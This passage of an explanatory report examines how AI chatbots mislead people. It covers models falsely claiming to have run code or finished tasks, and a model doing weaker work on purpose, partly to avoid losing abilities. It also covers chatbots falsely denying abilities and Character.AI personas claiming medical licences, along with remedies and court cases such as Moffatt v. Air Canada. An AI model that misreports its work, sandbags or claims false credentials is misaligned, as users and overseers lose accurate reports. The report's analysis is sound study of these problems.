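| The large model answers a random selection | 65% | 72% |
| The large model answers what the trained small model delegates | 73% | 80% |
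| The large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |

The large model answers the same number of questions in the two middle rows, so the gain of about eight points comes from better choices about which questions to delegate. The large model alone was still more accurate, but it costs more to run.

The models also applied what they had learned to new material. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, the larger of the two models chose to attempt 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. On the programming problems, the models' choices matched their own success more closely than an unrelated model's success, so they had learned more than which problems are hard in general. The results were weaker in science. When the four-billion-parameter model moved from mathematics to science, reinforcement learning had no advantage over training on written reasons.

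The rule for mathematics is too lenient for a product. If a model solves a question on only 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Training would then usually teach the model to answer a question that it gets wrong four times in five. Yang and colleagues also tried other rules, and a company whose customers see a single answer should choose a stricter one. Tax Expert's company could have the chatbot attempt old returns that accountants have checked, and train it to send customers to a human adviser for the kinds of return it seldom gets right.

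### Reports of work that never happened

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research lab Transluce, describes an OpenAI model that claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the claim, the model defended it with invented details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's tests and risks, later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it had not finished, or invented past experiences. The company calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, with or without intent.

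OpenAI tested o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in situations where an honest reply had to admit a problem. In one test, it removed the charts from a set of questions about charts. In another, it disabled the web browsing tool or made it return errors. A third test used programming tasks that the models could not complete, for example because they had no network access. The last row of the table comes from AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that have no proper answer or lack necessary information.

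| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies when the chart was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive replies when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about programming work | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench questions on which the model rightly held back | 44% | 53% |

o3's 87% on missing charts is striking because the model needed no special skill to notice that it had received no picture. GPT-5 did far better, but its reply was still deceptive in about one in six of the programming cases.

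OpenAI suspects that training causes some of this behaviour. If a grader rewards apparent success and can't always detect failure, a model may learn to produce work that looks finished. Another explanation is imitation. A model gains nothing by claiming that a ten-second task took it an afternoon, but a person might truthfully write the same thing. Imitation doesn't seem to fully explain an example from Halstead and Westover, who told OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, although the task was too long for it. They report that such requests often lead reasoning models to plan a false claim of success in the reasoning they write before they reply. Customers are misled in each case, but the remedies differ, because better information about its tools would not stop a model that has learned to produce work that looks finished.

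When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it repeated these tests and added tests for two habits it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on programming tasks chosen to provoke false reports, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The false reports were about what the model had done, which tools it had, what it had checked, and what it was doing in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that a search tool needed for the task was unavailable.

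These tests leave out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to prevent such behaviour, so the rates in those products should be lower. In a more realistic test, OpenAI had each model use simulated tools to redo the last step of each of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent. An automated monitor for misconduct flagged minor problems in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These include overstated confidence and exaggerated success but also other faults, so Astra's share of false reports is lower than 13.6%. Astra is much improved but still sometimes exaggerates what it has done.

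False reports are harder to notice in open-ended work than in a task like booking a restaurant, which a customer can check by phone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. To check the write-ups, Epoch AI needed the experimental results and people who could interpret them.

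### When "I can't" is false

Models also deny abilities they have. A model that learned about AI from descriptions of older chatbots may reply that it can't open images, even in a product where it can. Customers seldom discover this mistake, because those who believe the model have no reason to try the feature. False claims of ability are easier to catch, since customers may see the feature fail when they try it.

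"I can't" may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the company has forbidden the task, or that the model's training leads it to refuse. Suppose a tax company instructs its chatbot not to prepare two-state returns and to offer its human advisers instead. If the model could prepare a customer's return correctly, "I can't do that" is misleading. "I'm not able to prepare two-state returns in this service" is true, and the customer learns that another service might do it. The company can avoid misleading the customer without explaining its reasons.

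A model can also understate its ability by doing a task badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some research tasks without disclosing it. The weaker work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks refusing openly would arguably have been right in many of these cases. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research had earlier found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests where doing well would have made it lose some of its abilities, although it showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3.

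A user who is refused can look elsewhere, but a model that does weak work without disclosing it wastes her time and gives her a false idea of what it can do. She may also abandon a good plan because the model's version of it failed. She can rarely tell what happened. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that a model's actions alone may not show whether poor work was deliberate or the best it could do. The reasoning a model writes before acting can help, but OpenAI found this reasoning less revealing in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models.

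### An accurate list of tools

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what it can do in the product. When a conversation begins, the deployer's software checks which tools are connected and writes a list of what the model can and can't do into its instructions. For Tax Expert, the list might show that the model can read uploaded scans and fill in forms, but can't submit returns or do anything after the customer leaves. The deployer also instructs the model to answer questions about its abilities from this list. If a tool stops working, the software updates the list.

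The software should generate the model's list of tools from those actually connected, because a handwritten list will go out of date when the company adds or removes a tool. It also helps to include what the model cannot do, since a model that reads only "You can fill in forms" may still offer to submit them.

A tool list shows which tools a model can use, but not how well it uses them. Tax Expert can truthfully reply that it can read scans and then misread a 7 as a 1. To show how well it performs, the company would have to add its own test results, such as the error rate on two-state returns. A model may also fail to follow the list, especially in a long conversation, and it can lose access to a tool between messages.

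### Checking the log before reporting success

Ordinary software can check reports of completed work, because it keeps a log of every tool the model uses and every reply it gets. Suppose a later version of Tax Expert can file returns. The check could work like this:

1. The model sends the return through the filing tool.
2. The tax authority's system sends back a status and, if it accepts the return, a receipt number.
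3. The company's software, not the model, looks for that receipt in the log.
4. If the receipt is there, the customer sees "Accepted" with the number. If the authority has only received the return, she sees "Sent, waiting for a decision," and the company notifies her when the status changes.
5. If there is no reply or an error, the software blocks any message that the return is filed and tells the customer what to do before the deadline.

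This would catch most made-up claims of the kind Transluce described, because the log would have no record of the code the model claimed to have run. Asking the model "Are you sure?" is a weaker check. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, several Claude Sonnet models became better at telling good work from bad when they reviewed what they had submitted. But in a test Apollo Research ran for the GPT-6 Astra card, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 simulated research runs and repeated the false claims in reply to some follow-up questions.

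A log shows that an action took place, but not that it was the right one. Tax Expert can get a genuine receipt for a return with the wrong income on it. A coding agent's log can prove that it ran a test, but the test may not cover the fault the user wanted fixed. Some of the work a model claims to have done leaves almost no trace. If the model replies "I've carefully considered every deduction you could take," the log can show which documents the model opened but not whether it missed a deduction. The company could have the model list the deductions it considered, so that the customer or an accountant can compare them with an official list.

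### Rewarding the admission of failure

Developers can also change what they reward during training. For GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks had the same kinds of obstacles as the later tests, such as broken tools and missing images.

Whether this works depends on how often false reports get past the grader. Suppose a model has failed at a task. A false report of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it, which happens with probability *u*, and loses *c* points if the grader detects it. An honest admission earns *r* points. Honesty pays better when

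*r* > *u* − (1 − *u*)*c*.

Suppose a false report scores 1 point when the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts 30% of false reports and there is no penalty for the rest, a false report scores 0.3 points on average, so an admission must score more than that. If a detected false report loses 1 point, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and an admission scores better even if it gets zero. But if the grader accepts 90% of false reports, they average 0.8 points even with the penalty. Developers therefore need good graders most for the work that is hardest to check.

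Rewarding admissions can also produce false claims of inability. If all the tasks are impossible, a model that always gives up gets full marks, so the developer has to include tasks the model can do and give more points for completing them than for admitting failure. Even then, a model may learn to give up on a difficult task it might have completed with more effort, and its user will see only the admission.

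The GPT-5 results suggest that honesty learned in training carries over to other situations, but unevenly. The model improved most in tests that resembled its training, where the rate of deceptive replies about missing charts fell from 87% to 9%. On the broader AbstentionBench, it still answered 47% of the questions it should have declined to answer. A developer who reports only results from tests that resemble training may overstate how honest the model will be about unfamiliar failures.

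This training also can't help when the model hasn't noticed its failure. The models Barkan and colleagues tested often gave themselves a high chance of solving problems that they then failed. Tax Expert might misapply a rule on income from a second state and still have 90% internal confidence in the result. The message "I've completed your return correctly" would then match its estimate, and a reward for admitting known failures would not change the message.

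## Professional titles and human-like design

A chatbot can also mislead people about who is advising them, for example by saying "I'm a licensed therapist." Checking a log of the model's tool use can't reveal that this is false, because the claim isn't about a task the chatbot performed. A user who believes the claim has a reason to trust every answer that follows.

A professional title such as "doctor" implies competence, because people must pass examinations to earn it. It also implies professional standing, which no chatbot has: a licence that a board can take away, a duty of confidentiality, and somewhere for a patient to complain.

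Design can imply the same things without a title. A picture of a white coat suggests medical training, and "in my experience" suggests earlier patients. A "Thinking" display that runs for twenty seconds suggests care, sometimes rightly, but it looks the same before a wrong answer. Babel and colleagues count even the phrase "I think" as deceptive when a system is only performing statistical calculations. This seems too strict, because "I think your refund is $600" also warns the customer that the figure may be wrong. "In twenty years I've never seen this deduction refused" is much worse, because it presents made-up experience as evidence.

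An AI system's manner alone can affect how much people trust it. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, summarises a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased trust, and warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. Diep also cites a 2026 study of financial decision support by Reani and colleagues, which linked seeing a system as human-like to greater trust, including trust based on reasoned judgement. The study's link does not show which came first, because people who already trust a system may see it as more human. Kim and colleagues found only weak evidence that expressing doubt in the first person worked better than expressing it impersonally, so the pronoun "I" may matter less than an authoritative style.

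### Therapists and doctors on Character.AI

Character.AI is a service where users create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. A creator supplies little more than a name, a description and a greeting, and the company's language model writes the character's replies.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups complained to the FTC and every state about characters impersonating mental health providers on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) describes a Character.AI therapist with 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). The character claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999 and to hold a counselling licence. When asked for the licence number, it replied that its code of ethics forbade sharing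 it. It also promised confidentiality, although the company's terms let it use chats for purposes such as product development and marketing.

The groups then made their own character and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. When the tester wrote "glad to see you are a licensed therapist", the character still claimed a North Carolina licence and gave a number. This suggests that a creator's honest description may not prevent the claim, though the test doesn't show how often a character would make it unprompted.

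On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania accused the company behind Character.AI of practising medicine without a licence and asked a court to order it to stop. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

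White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that characters on five other services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter sometimes had to write the doctor's role first, and a user who does that knows the doctor is invented.

### The fiction notice

Character.AI answers that its characters are fictional. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a spokesperson saying that every chat carries prominent disclaimers and that users should not rely on characters for professional advice. In a statement quoted by LegalReader, the company said the disclaimers tell users to treat everything a character says "as fiction". According to the law firm Dechert, the legal argument is that someone who has been told a conversation is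 fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

This notice is more informative than "AI can make mistakes", because a user who believes it knows that the licence is invented. But the character can contradict it in conversation. Emilie said yes when asked "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?", a question a person may ask to check whether the notice applies to this character. The car salesmen at Peacock Buick undermined a correct written disclosure in much the same way.

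The company's argument is stronger for users who came for a story, because "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction. It is weaker for users who search for "licensed therapist" and find "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" in the results, since that looks like a directory entry.

The Pennsylvania case may not depend on reliance, because under the state's Medical Practice Act a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the harder question of whether a company practises medicine when its model outputs a claim to hold a medical licence.

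### After the bankruptcy

Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI in August 2025, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company, alleging among other things that self-titled "psychologists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they expected any buyer to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to end misleading claims about whether characters are human, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it filed but had not reached an agreement.

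The sale has so far gone ahead without those terms. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for buyers included none of the states' nine conditions, though the court could still add some when it approves a sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at more than $32 million. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The buyer promises to maintain the platform's safety standards but makes no specific commitment about professional titles. Existing users will keep their characters, so the therapist characters will presumably move to the new owner unless someone removes them.

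### California's AB 489

California has a law that applies largely regardless of what users believed. The state already reserved certain words and letters, such as "M.D.", for licensed health professionals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the earlier law explicitly covered only individuals or corporations misrepresented as medical providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed that October, extends the restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the reserved terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also forbids any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the advice.

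Because the law includes the word "functionality", it covers on-screen names and labels as well as advertisements, and presumably the model's own replies too. The table compares the law with the FTC's rule on deception.

| | AB 489 | FTC deception rule |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks it | A reserved term, or words implying a licensed human | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material |
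| Pictures and tone of voice | Not mentioned | Part of the net impression |
| Disclaimers | No stated exception | Can help if they correct the impression |
| Scope | Health care professions | Most consumer products |
| Who enforces it | The profession's licensing board or enforcement agency | The FTC |

A licensing board can act on the use of a reserved title without a consumer survey. Each use is a separate violation. If a character had 45,500 interactions with Californians and used a reserved title once in 1% of them, that would be 455 violations.

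A chatbot can comply with one part of AB 489 and still break the other. A chatbot named "AI Physician" that constantly identifies itself as software does not imply that a human is answering, but it may still break the ban on the reserved word. A white coat on its own breaks neither part, and "finds illnesses that clinics miss" claims competence without using a title. AB 489 leaves both of those cases to deception law. It also leaves Tax Expert and robot lawyers to deception law, because it covers only health care.

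Some states regulate the service as well as its label. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Nevada and Illinois laws are slightly older than AB 489. Under such a ban, a therapy chatbot is unlawful even if its name is honest. This makes users safer from impostors, but they may also lose a product that could have helped them.

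New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that, as Dechert describes it, would not let operators avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. Penalties would reach $15,000 a day. The bill then went to the state Assembly.

### Whether models admit to being AI in a role

Diep tested how a professional role changes what models disclose about themselves. The study covered 16 models with downloadable weights, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. Diep tested each model under six conditions, which were four professional roles, a plain "AI assistant" role and no role. Each model had 50 conversations per condition and answered four questions about its knowledge in each conversation, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" This produced 19,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came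 from an AI.

| Role | Disclosed in first answer | Disclosed in fourth answer | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or AI assistant | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | about 80% | 60.1% |
| Restaurant owner | 0.6% | about 56% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | about 43% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | about 37% | 24.0% |

The fourth question may have prompted answers about AI because it asked how the model knew that its explanations described its own "cognition". A patient is more likely to ask something like the first question, and the model presented as a neurosurgeon almost never answered that one by disclosing that it was an AI. Some answers described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations.

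None of the questions asked directly whether the model was an AI, so these rates do not show that the models would deny it if asked. The instructions also assigned a human past ("25 years of experience at top medical centers"), so a model that described a residency was following them. Diep tested one wording for each role and so can't separate the effect of the profession from that of the biography. Most of the answers date from late 2025, and the study included no closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

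Averaged over the professional roles, the disclosure rate ranged from 2.8% for a small Llama model to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and model size explained little of the variation. A company therefore has to test its own model in the role it intends to use.

A second experiment changed the neurosurgeon's instructions. With the original wording, 22.7% of answers disclosed that they came from an AI. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The effect of the second instruction varied greatly between models.

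Replacing "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" in a model's instructions reduced disclosure to 12.4%, although a company might expect the word "roleplaying" to make the model more open about the fiction. Users normally don't see these instructions.

Deployers may also want to hide that a product is AI. *Disclosure By Design*, a 2026 paper on identity transparency, includes a harsher test in which the model plays a 20-year-old woman called Jane and is told not to admit to being AI "under any circumstance". The test counts an ambiguous answer as a failure to disclose, which is sensible because an evasive reply doesn't help a user who has to ask.

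### When a persona is harmless

Many personas deceive nobody. A trainee nurse can practise giving bad news to a simulated patient, and a name and a friendly manner can make a product easier to approach. Babel and colleagues divide human-like design into four levels:

- no human-like claims;
- human-like features with reminders that the system is a machine;
- implied goals of its own;
- claimed feelings or a self.

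They recommend that most products remind people that they are machines. They would let exercise coaches and children's learning tools imply more if this improves results, and would allow products to claim feelings only in emergencies, such as to prevent a suicide. They have not tested these levels in an experiment, and they acknowledge doubts about whether a machine that keeps reminding people what it is can work as a tutor or companion.

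A persona is harmless if the user knows that the role is invented and nothing outside the story depends on it. The trainee nurse meets both conditions, but a depressed person who finds a "licensed" therapist through a search may meet neither. If that person wrote the role herself, she would know it was invented, but she could still follow an invented doctor's advice on a dose.

Companies can make up less about a product they sell for real advice. The company behind Tax Expert could give its chatbot a first name and a cheerful voice, but would have to remove any mention of years in practice.

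An AI playing a character should also leave its role when a user sincerely asks whether it is human or licensed. A model can't always tell a sincere question from a line in the story, but answering honestly can still be worthwhile. Suppose only one in fifty people who ask a fictional psychiatrist about its licence are serious. Answering honestly every time would interrupt 49 stories for each false belief it corrected. That is worthwhile if the false belief does more than 49 times as much harm as an interruption, which it almost certainly does for someone who might put off treatment for depression. The character can still make harmless fictional claims, such as a pirate captain's claim to own a ship.

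## How developers and deployers share responsibility

The developer of the model behind Tax Expert has tested it on thousands of problems, while the tax company knows what its customers ask. Customers deal only with the tax company, so they won't learn about a limit the developer has found unless the developer tells the tax company and the tax company tells them.

Suppose the developer finds that its model gets 40% of problems wrong when they combine the tax rules of two states. In the documentation, the developer reports 91% accuracy on finance questions overall and adds that results "may vary across jurisdictions". The tax company has not yet run its own tests, and its engineers choose the model for its 91% accuracy. They don't mention the remark about jurisdictions because it doesn't sound like a warning. The marketing staff hear only the 91% figure and write "Get your taxes right in minutes."

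The developer reported an average that obscured most of the problem, and the engineers didn't recognise the rest, but nobody in this chain lied. Workado made a similar omission when it copied the students' 98% figure without their "in-domain" label.

Information also has to travel from customers back to the developer. Customers may be the first to notice that the chatbot misreads one state's form, and the developer can't document the fault unless the tax company passes on their complaints.

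### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Information can also get lost within a single company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline had the correct rule on its website, but its chatbot gave a customer the wrong one.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words"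 but pointed out the link.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

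Rivers also rejected the argument about the link. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Companies that display notices such as "Check important info" expect customers to do much the same kind of checking. The link was also easy to ignore, because it looked like further reading and nothing indicated that the page contradicted the reply.

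Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.)

The decision has little authority because it is not a court decision and no court has to follow it, as Business Law Today notes. Hedley (2024), in a post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on a mailing list for legal scholars, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. Neither side had a lawyer, as far as the decision shows. Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers could not consider what testing a careful company would have done. He rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada had not produced them. A better-prepared company with clear terms might therefore fare better.

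His main point needs little authority to support it, however. Peacock Buick had to answer for what its salespeople told customers, and it would be odd if a company could escape that responsibility by replacing them with software.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot gave wrong answers about the city's own laws. The city announced a pilot of the chatbot for business owners in October 2023, alongside a plan for using AI responsibly (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). It promised "actionable and trusted information" (Allen, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, 2024). The city built the chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform and put it on MyCity, an official city website, where business owners had good reason to trust answers about city law.

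In 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that, according to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. City officials had been aware of the danger. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and added, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024).

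The chatbot's page had carried a note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the first reports, the city described it more prominently as a beta product, still in testing, and told users to double-check every answer and not to use any as "legal or professional advice" (THE CITY, 2024). But the city had built the chatbot to explain legal requirements to business owners, so users who followed this warning could not use it for its main purpose. Later, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before they could ask a question.

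The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still had problems two years after its launch. When auditors asked about rubbish disposal for businesses, it replied that it knew only about New York City government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer, so the first reply had falsely denied an ability it had. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

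The technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but it had not counted all the questions people asked. When the auditors did, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. Over two months, 70 people rated an answer and 50 of them were dissatisfied. The auditors reported this as 71%, while the office divided the negative ratings by all questions and got about 2%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, and someone who believes a wrong answer about tips has no reason to complain.

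Officials defended the inconsistency by saying that generative AI does not always give the same answer. That is true, but the city had chosen to use the technology on an official website. Officials also had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta, a label that suggests a product's faults are temporary. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

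Nobody could reasonably expect Microsoft to test whether the chatbot knew New York's rules on tips and cash. The city could have asked the officials who enforce those rules to check the chatbot's answers before launch.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to pass on some of this information, but its terms differ from the usual ones. A "provider" is a company that develops an AI model or system, or markets one under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Under the Act, the tax company would be the provider of Tax Expert, and an accountancy firm that used the chatbot for its clients would be a deployer.

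Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind Tax Expert, to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes the model's intended tasks, the size and format of its inputs, and the type of training data, but not error rates. A developer could therefore cover every item on the list and leave out the 40% figure, although it might still fail the general requirement. The article exempts many free, open-source models from this duty.

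Article 13 is more specific but covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The instructions for these systems must state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. This information would help Tax Expert's two-state customers, but a tax chatbot is probably not high-risk. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system, which may not pass them on to the public.

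The EU changed the timetable in 2026.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Companies that build on it | In force since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions for high-risk uses such as hiring (Article 13) | Organisations that use the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
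| Instructions for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules (Article 13) | Organisations that use the system | Postponed to August 2028 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates, and *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the Act will not take full effect until 2028. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly provided more time.

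The most detailed duty to disclose accuracy, in Article 13, is not yet in force. The duty owed directly to users is in force, but it covers only whether they are dealing with AI, not how reliable it is. Once Article 13 applies, a company will not be able to avoid it by putting its own name on another company's high-risk system, because companies that do this take on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

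### The states' suits against OpenAI

OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers the chatbot to the public, so it cannot blame a supplier for withholding test results. Nine US states have accused OpenAI of misleading consumers, but no court appears to have ruled on whether their claims are true.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promote ChatGPT as capable of nearly anything, from helping to run a 2,000-acre farm to managing people's health care, without disclosing that it makes mistakes. The state calls ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" and cites, among other examples, wrong tax advice that allegedly came with the assurance "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). Florida also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, despite knowing that it often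 gave false or dangerous information.

Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The complaint cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events, but that study also counted poor sourcing as a fault and covered several companies' products.

Claims about safety can also be ambiguous. The complaint opens by disputing OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", from a page about parental controls, with the words "Not so." Taken literally, the phrase describes the company's intention, and OpenAI can point to the protections it built. But parents may reasonably read it as a promise that the product is safe for their children, and a net-impression test would give their understanding more weight than the literal meaning.

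On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves.

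In reply to Florida, OpenAI listed its protections for minors, including age prediction and monitoring tools for parents (Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026)). Its October statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), called these protections "industry-leading" and added that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. These statements mostly concern children and do not address Florida's allegation that the advertisements should have disclosed ChatGPT's errors. OpenAI could point to the notice under the text box, but people who see an advertisement have not yet seen it.

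In separate private lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument would help OpenAI less against Florida's deception claim, because the state's consumer protection law covers services as well as goods.

A federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

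### Who should disclose which limit

The company that can most easily measure a limit should measure it, and the company that deals with the customer should explain it. For a product such as Tax Expert, the responsibilities divide as follows.

| Limit | Who should find it | How the customer should learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that ends at some date | Developer | From the model, when a rule may have changed since |
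| Missing tools | Deployer | From the model, using the deployer's list of connected tools |
| Weakness at a general kind of problem | Developer, which tells the deployer | From the deployer, if customers will have such problems |
| Errors on the product's own tasks | Deployer | From the deployer, beside the questions affected |
| No professional licence | Deployer | From the deployer, and from the model when asked |

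A developer that publishes only an average has not done its part. But the developer can't know every product that companies will build on its model, so its tests can't replace the deployer's own. A company that only passes on other companies' answers, as Nova AI does, should at least tell its customers so.

### Answers nobody foresaw

Customers may ask a deployer's chatbot anything, and the model may answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can approve every answer in advance. That would not have excused Air Canada or New York, because both could have predicted the questions at issue. The airline had a web page about bereavement fares because customers ask about them, and an employer can be expected to ask about the minimum wage.

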